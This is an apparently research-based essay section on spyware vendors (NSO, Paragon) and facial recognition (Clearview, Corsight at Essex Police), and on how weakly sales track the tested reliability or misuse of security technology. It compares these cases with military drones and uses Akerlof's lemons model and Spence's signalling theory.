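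The newest confirmed case is from Serbia. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the student protest movement, was hacked with Pegasus in 2026. Investigators found that at least 14 people in Serbia, including activists and opposition politicians, had been targeted with advanced spyware, though not necessarily Pegasus in every case. The targeting coincided with the run-up to local elections in March.

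### When the product works and the harm follows

An army that buys a drone wants it to miss less often, and so, for the most part, do the people living near its targets. With spyware, the buyer's interests can be completely opposed to those of the people it affects. If an agency wants to read a journalist's messages and the software delivers them, the product has worked as its maker intended. The agency will count the operation as a success, and if it recommends the product to another government, that success becomes part of the sales credential.

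WhatsApp sued NSO, accusing it of trying to infect about 1,400 devices in 2019, and said it had identified more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists among the targets (Space War, *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage*, 2019). If each of them used one device, they made up at least 7% of the total. The misuse rate could be higher or lower, because WhatsApp could not establish whether there was a lawful reason to watch the other targets, and there may have been one for a few of the 100. Even if Pegasus had infected all 1,400 devices, a buyer could not have learned from its 100% hit rate how many of them belonged to journalists.

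Lavender's error rate also leaves out some of the harm, but wrongly marking a man is at least a mistake by the army's own standard. Better software can't correct an agency's deliberate spying on a critic, because the agency intended it.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. The judge in the WhatsApp case referred to the "designed undetectability of Pegasus itself", Courthouse News reported. Police have a legitimate reason to want undetectable spyware, because a suspect who knows they are reading his messages will stop writing them. But outsiders learn about abuse only when the concealment fails. The cases that Citizen Lab and Amnesty confirm are therefore a sample of the operations in which it failed, and spyware that was harder to detect would leave them fewer cases to find.

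In its 2023 report, NSO claimed a "significant decrease in reports of product misuse" in 2022 and 2023 and credited its compliance work. That may be right, but reports can also fall because misuse becomes harder to detect. Suppose customers misuse a product against 100 people a year and investigators find one case in five. If investigators find only one in ten with the next version, known cases fall from 20 to 10 while customers still spy on 100 people. NSO may also have had fewer customers after the blacklisting, which would reduce reports even if the remaining customers behaved no differently.

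### NSO's safeguards

NSO Group (2021) says in a press release that it sells only to "vetted-and-approved" state agencies. Its contracts require customers to use Pegasus only to prevent or investigate crime and terrorism, and to report potential misuse to the company immediately. NSO can suspend or end the service if customers break these terms. Its lawyers say it investigates all credible claims of misuse and has shut down customers' systems several times.

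According to Deccan Herald's *NSO Group flagged misuse risk of its spyware before Pegasus row erupted*, NSO investigated 12 reports of misuse in 2020 and rejected about 15% of potential new opportunities over human rights concerns between May 2020 and April 2021. If the figures are right, NSO gave up revenue, which a company with no interest in screening would not do. But the figures are NSO's own, and Amnesty International complained in *NSO Group’s new transparency report is “another missed opportunity”* that NSO's 2021 transparency report "reads more like a sales brochure". Outsiders can't judge the screening without knowing which states NSO accepted as customers.

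The State Department case shows that NSO can cut off customers but can also miss an operation. The company ended the relevant customers' access before it had finished investigating, although it said it had no indication that they had used its tools. It acted after an inquiry from Reuters, not because a customer had reported itself or its own monitoring had caught the operation.

Even a vendor that vets governments carefully does not vet the people they target. As a member of the European Union, Poland would presumably have looked like a safer customer than most, but its anti-corruption bureau targeted Brejza.

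### The blacklisting and the WhatsApp judgment

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which stops American companies from supplying listed firms with technology without a licence. The department said foreign governments had used NSO's spyware to target officials, journalists and activists. The listing made NSO a riskier supplier and almost closed the American market to it, though it did not forbid other countries to buy Pegasus.

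In the WhatsApp case, Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable on 20 December 2024 for breaking two computer misuse laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury then awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to Davis Polk's *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*. The punitive award was 376 times the compensation. *US court bars NSO Group from installing spyware on WhatsApp* (Chapman, 2025) reports that Hamilton cut it in October 2025 to about $4 million, nine times the compensation, because NSO's conduct fell short of the "particularly egregious" standard needed for the larger sum.

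The judge also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, which may hurt the company more than the damages. NSO had told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to SC Media's *Court cuts NSO Group’s damages to Meta by 97%*. NSO had reason to exaggerate because it was fighting the injunction, but losing a lawful route to users of such a popular app would weaken almost any phone spyware.

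The court found that NSO had unlawfully intruded on WhatsApp, a finding that would have held even if all 1,400 targets had been drug traffickers. The judgment therefore gives spyware sellers a reason to avoid attacking WhatsApp, but no direct reason to care whom their customers watch.

In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had taken control, and David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, became its chairman. He wrote in a January 2026 transparency report that the world is far safer when NSO's products are in "the right hands within the right countries". The report names none of those countries, according to TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told TechCrunch that NSO was campaigning to get off the Entity List and needed to show it had changed. TechNadu's *Spyware Vendor’s Pall Mall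 Claims Trigger Civil Society Backlash* notes that NSO has not disclosed which clients it dropped for misuse. The article also covers criticism of NSO's references to the Pall Mall Process, an international effort to set rules for commercial hacking tools.

NSO's effort to get off the list suggests that blacklisting hurt it. The Serbian infection shows that blacklisting did not end the use of Pegasus, though that customer may have signed its contract years ago. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation in Beirut, notes that governments keep getting caught with such tools despite Pegasus's infamy. Loewenstein argues that scandals advertise spyware by showing that it works. That would explain why governments keep using it, but so would an ordinary need to read encrypted messages, and buyers don't publish their reasons.

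In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, whose Predator spyware had been used against the journalist Thanasis Koukakis. It was the first conviction of its kind in Europe, according to Rijtano. The court suspended the sentences pending appeal, and nobody has identified who ordered the surveillance.

### Paragon's cleaner reputation

Paragon, founded in Israel in 2019, tried to avoid NSO's fate. Before approaching its first customer, it took advice from prominent Americans and raised money from US investors, according to Packet Storm's *Cyberweapon manufacturers plot to stay on the right side of US*, a repost of a Financial Times article. It then won the US government as a customer while NSO was on the blacklist. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) cites a 2022 press report that the Drug Enforcement Administration had used Graphite, Paragon's spyware.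 Such a customer may be worth more to Paragon as a reference for other buyers than as a source of revenue.

Documents obtained by 404 Media and reported in *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* show how Paragon pitched Graphite to ICE. The company wrote that it sold only to agencies from a list of places that had passed its checks on their commitment to democracy, human rights and the rule of law. It also promised to help customers work while "minimizing the risk of exposure and attribution". These promises are compatible when an agency has a proper warrant, but if an agency is abusing the tool, help with staying hidden protects it from scrutiny that might expose the abuse.

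Italy presumably passed Paragon's checks. In January 2025 WhatsApp disclosed that someone had used Graphite to target about 90 of its users in various countries. According to Sandvik, Citizen Lab later confirmed that the targets in the Italian case included two journalists and two activists. Paragon cancelled its contracts with Italy's domestic and foreign intelligence services but did not investigate the allegations.

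Losing a customer hurts a seller, and NSO's critics have long asked for such action, but the cancellation did not establish what had happened. Rijtano reports that Copasir, the Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee, found the surveillance of three activists lawful, which the activists dispute. If Copasir is right, Italian law permitted what the activists call an abuse, and a seller's promise to work only with countries under the rule of law offers little protection against it.

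Paragon also has no technical way to detect customers' misuse of Graphite or disable their systems, according to Sandvik's account of the Wired investigation. If the software really does fail within 12 hours without updates, the company could stop a customer by withholding updates. But it would first have to learn of the misuse, most likely from the victims or the press. Sandvik is wary of relying on a cut-off because Citizen Lab found that Russia had used another company's phone extraction tool after that company cancelled the contract.

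### ICE buys after the warning

ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024, without competing bids. Within weeks, the Biden administration ordered work to stop while it checked whether the deal complied with an executive order restricting government use of commercial spyware. The Trump administration reactivated the contract in August 2025. By then WhatsApp's disclosure and the Italian scandal were public, so ICE went ahead knowing things about its vendor that NSO's early customers may not have known about theirs.

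In an April 2026 letter to lawmakers, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, said he had approved the technology because of fentanyl and terrorist organisations' use of encrypted messages. NSO's success stories feature the same kinds of targets. Paragon's proposal also mentioned enforcing immigration laws, which covers far more people. *ICE Tells Lawmakers It's Using Spyware in Fight Against Fentanyl* (Gallagher, 2026) reports ICE's assurance that its use of the technology complies with the constitution.

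Outsiders can't check that assurance. ICE identified 673 pages that might be relevant to 404 Media's request, but had released 77 by June 2026, most of them heavily redacted. In a July letter published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2026), Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that his staff had been asking for a briefing since December without a substantive answer. He still wanted to know whether ICE had ever used Graphite, and against whom.

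Peters also asked whether ICE independently reviews the security of Graphite's updates. If Paragon's 12-hour figure is right, the agency might have only that long to examine an essential update before losing the use of the tool. That would leave almost no time for the repeat testing that the Pentagon's AI manual requires after changes to a fielded system.

The contract closed on 20 January 2026, and in May the Department of Homeland Security said ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner. The department would not say whether ICE still had access to Paragon's tools. Nothing public indicates that poor performance or concern about misuse ended the deal.

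Paragon has meanwhile become more valuable to investors. The American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought it in 2024 for more than $500 million, according to Verdict's *RED Lattice acquires Paragon*, and merged it with REDLattice, a US cyber company. *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the two had combined revenue of $267 million in the year to June 2026, up 29%. ICE's whole contract was worth less than 1% of that revenue. The total includes REDLattice's other work, so it doesn't show how much Graphite's sales grew, but the business evidently survived the Italian scandal.

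REDLattice plans to go public on Nasdaq by merging with Bold Eagle, a listed shell company, at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Edwards, 2026, *REDLattice to Go Public Through Bold Eagle SPAC Merger*). Some investors face pressure to look harder at the business. *Beware of spyware* (Khan and Oribhabor, 2026) describes letters that Access Now sent to four pension funds with money in AE Industrial.

In October, Bold Eagle's shareholders extended its merger deadline to June 2027, according to Equibles' *BEAG · Bold Eagle Acquisition Corp. · Documents*. Holders of 15.4 million shares took back about $165 million, leaving roughly $111 million in the company's trust account. Shareholders in shell companies often withdraw for reasons unrelated to the target, so these withdrawals are weak evidence of unease about spyware.

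Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Smalley that a listing would make Paragon more transparent and give shareholders some influence, though she called it a bad sign for anyone trying to limit the spread of spyware. Securities filings would include more information about the company's revenue and legal risks, but not normally the number of journalists whose phones its customers had hacked.

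## Facial recognition: from wars in Ukraine and Gaza to police use

Facial recognition is much easier to test than spyware. A tester can put volunteers' photographs on a police watchlist, send the volunteers past a camera and count how many the software finds. Software from Clearview AI of New York and Corsight AI of Israel has been used in war, and both companies also sell to police or immigration agencies. Of the two, only Corsight's software has had a published test of this kind, and the results came out more than a year and a half after a British police force began using it regularly.

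### Clearview AI in Ukraine

Clearview collects photos from social media and other public websites. A user uploads a picture of an unknown face, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, the company gave Ukraine's government free access. Reuters reported at the time that more than 2 billion of Clearview's roughly 10 billion images came from VKontakte, a Russian social network, which made the service unusually useful for identifying Russian soldiers.

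By early April, Clearview had created more than 200 accounts at five Ukrainian agencies, whose staff had run more than 5,000 searches, according to The New York Times. At about 25 searches per account, officials evidently found the service worth trying. But a buyer would need to know how many searches returned the right person, the wrong person or no match. In November 2023, TIME reported that over 1,500 officials were using Clearview and that it had helped them identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. Neither Clearview nor Ukraine appears to have published an estimate of how many of these identifications were wrong.

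Ukrainian officials used Clearview's software to identify dead Russian soldiers and contact their families, so a wrong match could have led them to tell parents that a living son was dead. Clearview's algorithm had done well in 2021 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but those tests used pictures such as visa photos and mugshots, not the faces of people killed in battle. The software also searched 10 billion photographs, which will include many lookalikes.

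Clearview used its work in Ukraine to promote itself. Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, described the work to journalists, and the company featured Ukraine on its website. Clearview needed to repair its reputation as well as sell its product, because privacy regulators in Canada, Australia and France had found before the war that it broke the law by collecting people's photographs.

The war alone can't explain Clearview's American sales, because US agencies were already customers. ICE signed a $224,000 contract in August 2020, a year and a half before the invasion. Its later purchases were much bigger, including a $3.75 million contract that 404 Media reported in September 2025. In February 2026, WIRED reported that Customs and Border Protection would pay $225,000 for a year's access. By then, though, immigration enforcement had far more money, and ICE was buying other surveillance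 technology. ICE also had five years of its own experience with Clearview, which should have been more informative than Ukraine's search counts.

### Corsight in Gaza

Corsight's use in war became public through a leak. In *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza*, Frenkel (2024) reported for The New York Times that the Israeli military was using Corsight's software and Google Photos to identify Palestinians. In November 2023, soldiers at a checkpoint detained the poet Mosab Abu Toha after the system matched him to a list of wanted people. They released him two days later. If the software recognised him correctly, the mistake was in the list, and a test of face matching would not have caught it.

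Other errors seem to have been false matches. An analysis by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes whistleblowers' accounts of biometric systems that flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, leading to wrongful arrests and interrogations. None of these accounts gives an error rate or separates Corsight's mistakes from Google's. They also differ on which product picked faces out of crowds and grainy drone footage. The Jerusalem Post credits Corsight, while the Lieber Institute mentions Google Photos.

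No Corsight advertisement that mentions Gaza appears to have surfaced, although the laboratory thesis implies that the company would advertise this work. Information about the programme came from three Israeli security officials who considered it a misuse of time and resources, according to The Jerusalem Post. Corsight declined to comment to The New York Times. The company did advertise abilities that would be useful in a war. Frenkel reported that its president, Robert Watts, had posted on LinkedIn that month that the software could cope with darkness, extreme angles and poor-quality images, even from drones. Journalists and critics seem to have made the explicit link between Gaza and Corsight's sales elsewhere.

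### What Essex Police knew at the start

Essex Police, which covers a county east of London, tried live facial recognition in 2023 and began using it regularly in August 2024. Digital Barriers supplies the system, which runs Corsight's algorithm. Cameras film a busy street, and the software compares every passing face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. It scores each comparison out of 100 and raises an alert if the score reaches a set threshold. An officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to send someone to speak to the person.

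*Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) lists the evidence that the Essex force had gathered, none of which concerns military use. This is the buyer's own account, because Jennings is the officer who authorises the deployments. Essex was choosing its system between January and July 2024, and Frenkel's article appeared in March, so the force could have known about the reported errors in Gaza before its first regular deployment. It is unclear whether it did.

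Its main evidence on bias was two American tests from 2022, the results of which Corsight provided. In the first, NIST measured how often algorithms wrongly match photographs of two different people. At a threshold that produced one false match per 1,000 pairs for white men, Corsight's rate was 1 in 909 for Black women and 1 in 2,000 for white women. Jennings's assessment presents the difference, 0.0006, as the smallest of any algorithm tested, but the rate for Black women was more than twice the rate for white women.

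The threshold is also too loose for street use. Essex's watchlists contain about 2,000 faces, so at one error per 1,000 comparisons, the average passer-by would match two of them by mistake. Police have to use a much stricter threshold, and the NIST figures don't show how large the gap between groups would be at that level. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information to support Corsight's accuracy figures or its claim to have essentially the least biased algorithm. That claim was still in the force's assessment in February 2026.

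In the second test, by the US Department of Homeland Security, Corsight's algorithm reportedly identified 99.8% of people overall and at least 99.3% in every skin-tone group. Those results are excellent, but they came from a different setting and were two years old when Essex started.

In July 2024 the force spent two days testing the system on officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. It recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 45, then chose 55 to be more cautious. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, therefore went too far when it accused the force of having "deployed a system they had not even tested". But Jennings doesn't say how many officers took part or what share of them the software found. Campaigners also pointed out, in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, that the force's earlier equality assessment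 had relied on a recommended threshold of 60 from a test of another company's algorithm.

Once the cameras were in use, their record also became a credential. Within weeks, the force reported 30 alerts and 16 arrests "without a single incorrect alert", according to the BBC's *Facial recognition cameras lead to seven arrests*. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reported that by February 2025 the software had scanned 383,356 faces and produced 61 alerts, only one of them false. These figures are impressive, but they measure only false alerts, not how often the software misses someone on the watchlist.

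### Two tests with very different results

Testers measure the two kinds of failure separately. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system finds when they pass the camera. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of people not on the watchlist who wrongly trigger an alert. If 100 people on the watchlist walk past and the system finds 80, its TPIR is 80%. If 10,000 other people walk past and two of them trigger an alert, its FPIR is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a police force gets fewer false alerts but misses more of the people it is looking for.

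Two teams tested Corsight's algorithm for Essex Police at its usual threshold of 55. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used 2022 video of 401 recruits, mostly actors and police cadets, mixing with crowds in London and Cardiff. University of Cambridge researchers had actors walk past the force's own vans in Chelmsford, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* gives further details of the Cambridge sample.

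| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Recorded video, July and August 2022 | Live cameras, February 2025 |
| Participants | 401 | 188 |
| Observations | 3,988 | 2,251 |
| TPIR at threshold 55 | 89% | 51% |
| Black participants' TPIR compared with white participants' | 3 points higher, not statistically significant | About 10 points higher, statistically significant |

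The samples are far too large for chance to explain a gap of 38 percentage points in TPIR. The laboratory's test conditions were easier. The weather was bright, and participants had been told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Their watchlist photographs were good portraits taken the same day, while a wanted person's photograph may be several years old. Light and location matter, because the laboratory's own results ranged from 84% on one day to 93% on another. The cameras and software settings may also have differed.

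The Cambridge figure is probably the better guide for Essex, since it came from the force's own vans on a street where it might use them. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent body that advises public services in Essex, suggested that the police bring both teams together to explain the difference. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a public summary of the studies, does not explain it and says both showed that the algorithm "performs at a high level". That description is generous, because the system missed half the people it was looking for in the Cambridge study.

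The two teams agree more closely on who was easiest to find. In the laboratory's test, the system found 94% of Black men and 86% of white men. That difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the Cambridge result. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told journalists that an offender walking past Essex's cameras was more likely to be identified if he was Black. The people identified really are on the list, so these are not false accusations, but the police catch listed people from some groups more often than from others.

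False alerts are a greater danger to the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. At a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory recorded seven false alerts involving three people, none of them white. It judged the algorithm equitable at that setting because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but it also noted that seven alerts were too few to reveal a difference. At a threshold of 45, there were 48 false alerts, and the rate was 5% for Black women and zero for white women. Raising the threshold prevents most false alerts, but the test can't show whether the remaining ones fall equally on all groups.

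Cambridge recorded six false alerts, four of them for Black people, who made up 24% of the observations. If the errors had fallen at random, four or more would have involved Black people about 3% of the time, assuming the six alerts were independent. The researchers called the finding suggestive rather than conclusive. Jennings's summary of the same study is much firmer: "Disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification."

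### The pause, the audit and the restart

Essex Police stopped using the cameras on 26 August 2025. According to Jennings's assessment, they did so because the system had produced three false alerts in nine days and because they wanted to deal with the Cambridge findings. In statements to journalists, the force mentioned only the possible bias.

On its website, the force blames all four of its false alerts on poor-quality watchlist images, but Jennings's details support that explanation for only two. In the first, in October 2024, someone had uploaded a thumbnail instead of the original photograph. Corsight changed the software to reject such images, but another tiny one got through in August 2025. The third alert involved a photograph of reasonable quality and scored 55.19, just above the threshold. The fourth involved a large, detailed image of a missing child, seen from the side. It scored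 75.46, so raising the threshold by a few points would not have prevented it. The National Physical Laboratory had seen no false alert above 61, but its watchlist consisted of custody-style photographs, which differ from a family's picture of a missing child.

Corsight and the police then tightened the settings. A live face must now be at least 60 pixels across, up from 50, before the software tries to match it, and a face on the watchlist must be at least 100. Corsight also adjusted the algorithm to reduce the difference in TPIR between groups. According to the Data Ethics Committee, it did this after both teams' analyses, so the two published scores may not describe the software now in use. Essex Police does not appear to have published a new trial with volunteers.

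The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited the force with its consent in November 2025. It found a "reasonable" level of assurance that the force's live facial recognition complied with data protection law. The audit checked policies and procedures and did not retest accuracy. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called on all forces to test routinely for bias.

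The force also had to decide whether to change its threshold. The Cambridge researchers thought it could safely go lower, which would find more wanted people. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised that lowering it to 51 would raise the TPIR by 1.7 percentage points, but that this might not justify a 0.23-point rise in false alarms. The 0.23 figure seems to be based on the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000 images. Scaled to 2,000 images by the laboratory's own method, the rise is about 0.003 points, or one extra false alert for every 39,000 faces. The case for a lower threshold is therefore stronger than Taylor's advice suggests, but Essex stayed at 55.

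Deployments resumed in April 2026. In January, while Essex's cameras were off and before either study was published, the Home Office had announced that the number of facial recognition vans available to police in England and Wales would rise from 10 to 50. Officials may have seen the laboratory's results privately, since police bodies had commissioned the test. Corsight's software has also reached a national British programme through Digital Barriers, though other forces use other companies' algorithms.

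A separate dispute shows more clearly what some police buyers want. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, covers the system that searches stored custody photographs for a suspect's face. Forces complained that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, and they successfully lobbied to keep using a version known to be biased.

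Corsight AI (2026) promoted the laboratory's results in a press release ten days after their publication. In the summer, the company announced that Essex Police had made 57 arrests since the restart with no false matches.

### Sixty expected false alerts and none reported

Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the company's figures of 22 deployments, 353,000 faces, 173 alerts and 143 interventions, in which officers approached someone. It also quotes the National Physical Laboratory's false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1 in 5,700. At that rate, 353,000 faces should have produced about 62 false alerts.

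Most of the difference comes from the size of the watchlist. Every extra photograph is another chance for a passer-by to resemble someone, so as long as false alerts are rare, their number grows roughly in proportion to the list. The laboratory used a watchlist of 180,000 photographs and got seven false alerts in 3,988 passes, or about 1 in 570. It divided that rate by ten to estimate a rate of 1 in 5,700 for 18,000 photographs. The watchlists in Essex Police's recent deployment records are much smaller, at 1,872 to 2,645 entries.

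| Assumption | False alert rate | Expected in 353,000 faces |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory rate, 18,000 photographs | 1 in 5,700 | 62 |
| Laboratory rate, 2,645 photographs | 1 in 39,000 | 9 |
| Laboratory rate, 1,872 photographs | 1 in 55,000 | 6 |
| Essex's own record before the pause | 1 in 647,000 | 0.5 |

Zero false alerts is still hard to reconcile with the six to nine expected. If false alerts were independent, the chance of seeing none would be between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 9,000.

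However, the laboratory's rate is uncertain because it is based on only seven alerts from three people. The standard error is 0.13 percentage points on a rate of 0.17%, so the true figure could easily be several times lower.

The people in the test also differed from those in Essex. The laboratory deliberately used a watchlist divided equally among Asian, Black and white faces, and none of its 168 white participants triggered a false alert at 50 or above. Essex is mostly white. If the software makes most of its mistakes with Black and Asian faces, it will make fewer in Essex than in the test or in a more diverse city, so a clean record in Essex would be a poor guide for a police force in such a city.

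The threshold can't explain the difference, because it was 55 in both cases. The software update probably isn't the main reason either. Before the pause, with the old settings, Jennings counted only 4 false alerts among 2,586,230 faces. At that rate, zero in 353,000 would be unremarkable. (The force's website gives the earlier total as "more than 108,000" faces, which must be wrong, since it had passed 383,000 by early 2025.)

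The force and the laboratory may also be counting different things. The laboratory counted repeated sightings of a participant as one pass. Essex reports "faces seen", and if that total counts some people two or three times, the number of people who passed the cameras is lower.

Essex Police counts an alert as false if the operator rejects the match or if officers discover the mistake when they speak to the person. But 30 of the 173 alerts did not lead to an intervention. Officers may have lost the person in the crowd or had a good reason not to approach. Nobody confirmed the person's identity in those cases, so the alerts count as correct only because an operator thought the two faces looked alike. They could include six to nine mistakes, although there is no evidence that they do.

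One of the force's recent records lists no incorrect alerts but one "incorrect intervention". Perhaps the software was right and an officer stopped the wrong person in a crowd. If so, the company's claim of no false matches would still be true despite the mistaken stop.

Together, the small watchlists, the local population and the weak laboratory estimate could plausibly explain the missing false alerts. Essex's low rate before the pause makes the company's claim more credible. Corsight also claims that the force could not have carried out the same 143 interventions with its older methods, which is harder to check because nobody tested the old and new methods side by side.

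### The people the cameras missed

Arrests can't show how many wanted people walked past undetected. Calculating a TPIR requires the number of people on the watchlist who passed the camera, which nobody knows on an ordinary street. When the software fails to recognise a wanted person, it deletes their facial data within 0.4 seconds, as it does for any other passer-by. The force told the Data Ethics Committee that it was "not possible to determine who may have been missed".

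Suppose all 173 alerts after the restart were correct. If the software finds 89% of the watchlisted people who walk past, about 194 walked past and it missed 21. If it finds 51%, about 341 walked past and it missed 168. The police would see the same 173 alerts and make the same 57 arrests either way. Scanning another million faces would not show them which figure was right, so both research teams used people whose movements they knew.

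The same problem hides bias. Essex Police reviewed its past deployments and found no sign of disparity between groups after an alert, intervention or arrest, but that data leaves out people who never triggered an alert. The force also doesn't routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so it can't check whether Black people account for a larger share of alerts than of the list.

Police can find some of the people the live system missed by replaying the video, which they keep for up to 31 days. Essex did this after its first false alert, in October 2024. Four of the live system's five alerts that day were correct. When officers ran the same footage and watchlist at a threshold of 40, the software flagged four more people who appeared to be on the list, though officers could not be certain. If they were, the live system had found four out of eight, almost exactly the rate Cambridge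 later measured. Eight people is a tiny sample, however, and even the replay would have missed anyone who scored below 40.

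## Whether buyers reward speed over reliability: the cases compared

The facial recognition system used in Essex is one of the few products in these cases that independent testers measured under known conditions. The table compares it with nine others. If buyers reward speed over reliability, sellers should rarely lose orders over poor results, so the last column matters most.

| Product | Claim | Who held the data | Independent check | Did orders follow the results? |
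|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | 96% of engagements successful, later 59% | US Army | Yes, after the war | No. Work on upgrades continued |
| Spike Firefly | "Pinpoint strikes" | Rafael and the Israeli army | None published | Unknown |
| V-BAT | Works under Russian jamming | Shield AI and its users | Two-day jamming test near Kyiv | Probably. Ukraine then asked for hundreds of the company's systems |
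| HX-2 | Front-line testing succeeded | Ukrainian units and Helsing | Army trials; combat scores leaked | In part. Ukraine reportedly paused orders, but Germany bought it |
| Virtus | Serving at the front in Ukraine | Stark and two armies | Army trials, with four early misses | Unclear. Germany ordered after a later trial went better |
| Altius | Destroyed targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars | Anduril and its users | US Air Force demonstration, with crashes | In part. Ukraine's security service dropped it, but Taiwan kept its order |
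| Maven | 13,000 targets in 38 days | Pentagon | None published | Unknown. Poland bought it without a public error rate |
| Pegasus | Helps to stop terrorists and criminals | Government customers | Of misuse, not performance | In part. The US blacklisted NSO, but other governments still use Pegasus |
| Clearview AI | Identified 230,000 Russians | Clearview and Ukraine | None of the wartime matches | Unknown. US agencies bought more |
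| Corsight | Arrests with no false matches | Essex Police | Two trials with volunteers | Briefly. The force paused, then resumed |

None of these sellers appears to have lost most of its customers over poor performance. NSO received the heaviest penalty, blacklisting, because of how its customers used a product that worked.

### Lemons and labels

George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) explains how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Akerlof used the example of used cars, but the reasoning also applies to drones. Suppose a careful company makes a drone for $80,000 that is worth $100,000 to an army, and a hasty company makes one for $30,000 that is worth $40,000. If half the drones on sale are of each kind and they look the same, a sensible army will pay no more than their average value, $70,000. The careful company would lose at least $10,000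 on every sale, so it stops selling. Only the hasty company's drones are left, and the price falls to $40,000 at most, although the army would have paid $90,000 for a drone it knew to be good.

Instead of leaving the market, a real arms maker can cut the tests that made its drone expensive, which is worse for the buyer.

Armies can judge quality better than people buying used cars, because they can run trials, order a small batch first and ask their allies. But the used-car buyers in Akerlof's model want quality, while a government that doesn't count bystander deaths won't pay extra for a weapon that causes fewer of them, even if it knows which weapon that is. Better information could therefore improve reliability without improving safety much.

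Sellers of good products can try to solve Akerlof's problem by sending a signal. Michael Spence showed in "Job Market Signaling" (1973) when this works. An employer can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree harder to get. If everyone can get it with the same effort, the employer learns nothing from it about an applicant's ability.

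So the value of "combat proven" depends on how much harder it is for a poor weapon to earn the label than for a good one. The next table compares two hypothetical rules for awarding it.

| True hit rate per launch | Chance of at least one hit in 10 launches | Chance of at least 14 hits in 20 launches |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 91% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 6% |
| 20% | 89% | About 2 in a million |

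Suppose half the drones on the market hit 80% of the time and half hit 20% of the time. If one hit in ten launches is enough, hearing that a drone is "combat proven" raises the chance that it's one of the good ones from 50% to only 53%. Under the stricter rule, the label would make a buyer almost certain. (The 80% drone would miss out 9% of the time, which is the price of a strict rule.)

The "combat proven" label is also cheap to earn with an unreliable drone. A drone that hits 20% of the time needs five launches on average to get its first hit, and one that hits 80% of the time needs 1.25. At $50,000 a drone, the lower hit rate costs the maker less than $200,000 extra, a tiny sum beside the €269 million that Germany approved for each of its two drone suppliers.

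Getting a product into a war takes money, staff and often months of repairs, so the "combat proven" label probably excludes companies with no working product. Beyond that, it may reflect a company's funding as much as its product's quality. The jamming test that the V-BAT passed near Kyiv was a much better indicator of quality because, according to a Ukrainian pilot, many other drones failed it.

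A company with an excellent drone could avoid this problem by publishing the results of every launch, including the failures. Buyers could then assume that any company that refused had a poor drone. But armed forces have good reasons to hide weaknesses from an enemy, so a company may be withholding its results legitimately, and companies with poor drones can give the same explanation.

### Does failure cost a seller orders?

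The cases suggest that buyers near the fighting tolerate failure less than distant buyers do. Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius, and Ukraine reportedly paused orders for the HX-2, but Germany and Taiwan went ahead with their purchases. Toh and Ayoub describe a similar split across the American industry. Ukraine made only limited use of start-ups' autonomous drones, which proved error-prone and hard to repair there. Meanwhile, Anduril and Palantir increased their share of US defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors. Most of Palantir's business is software, though, and revenue figures don't show why a customer bought.

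This is only a hypothesis, because distance wasn't the only difference between these buyers. Other governments paid for many of the drones in Ukraine, so a unit could abandon one without losing money. Taiwan had signed a contract and would have had to get out of it. And some distant buyers ordered before the failures became public.

The Patriot and Lavender are counterexamples. The US Army was fighting in 1991 and still believed the Patriot worked, partly because its crews' screens showed misses as probable kills. Israeli intelligence officers kept using Lavender even though they put its error rate at about 10%. They were close to the war, but the errors harmed Palestinians rather than them.

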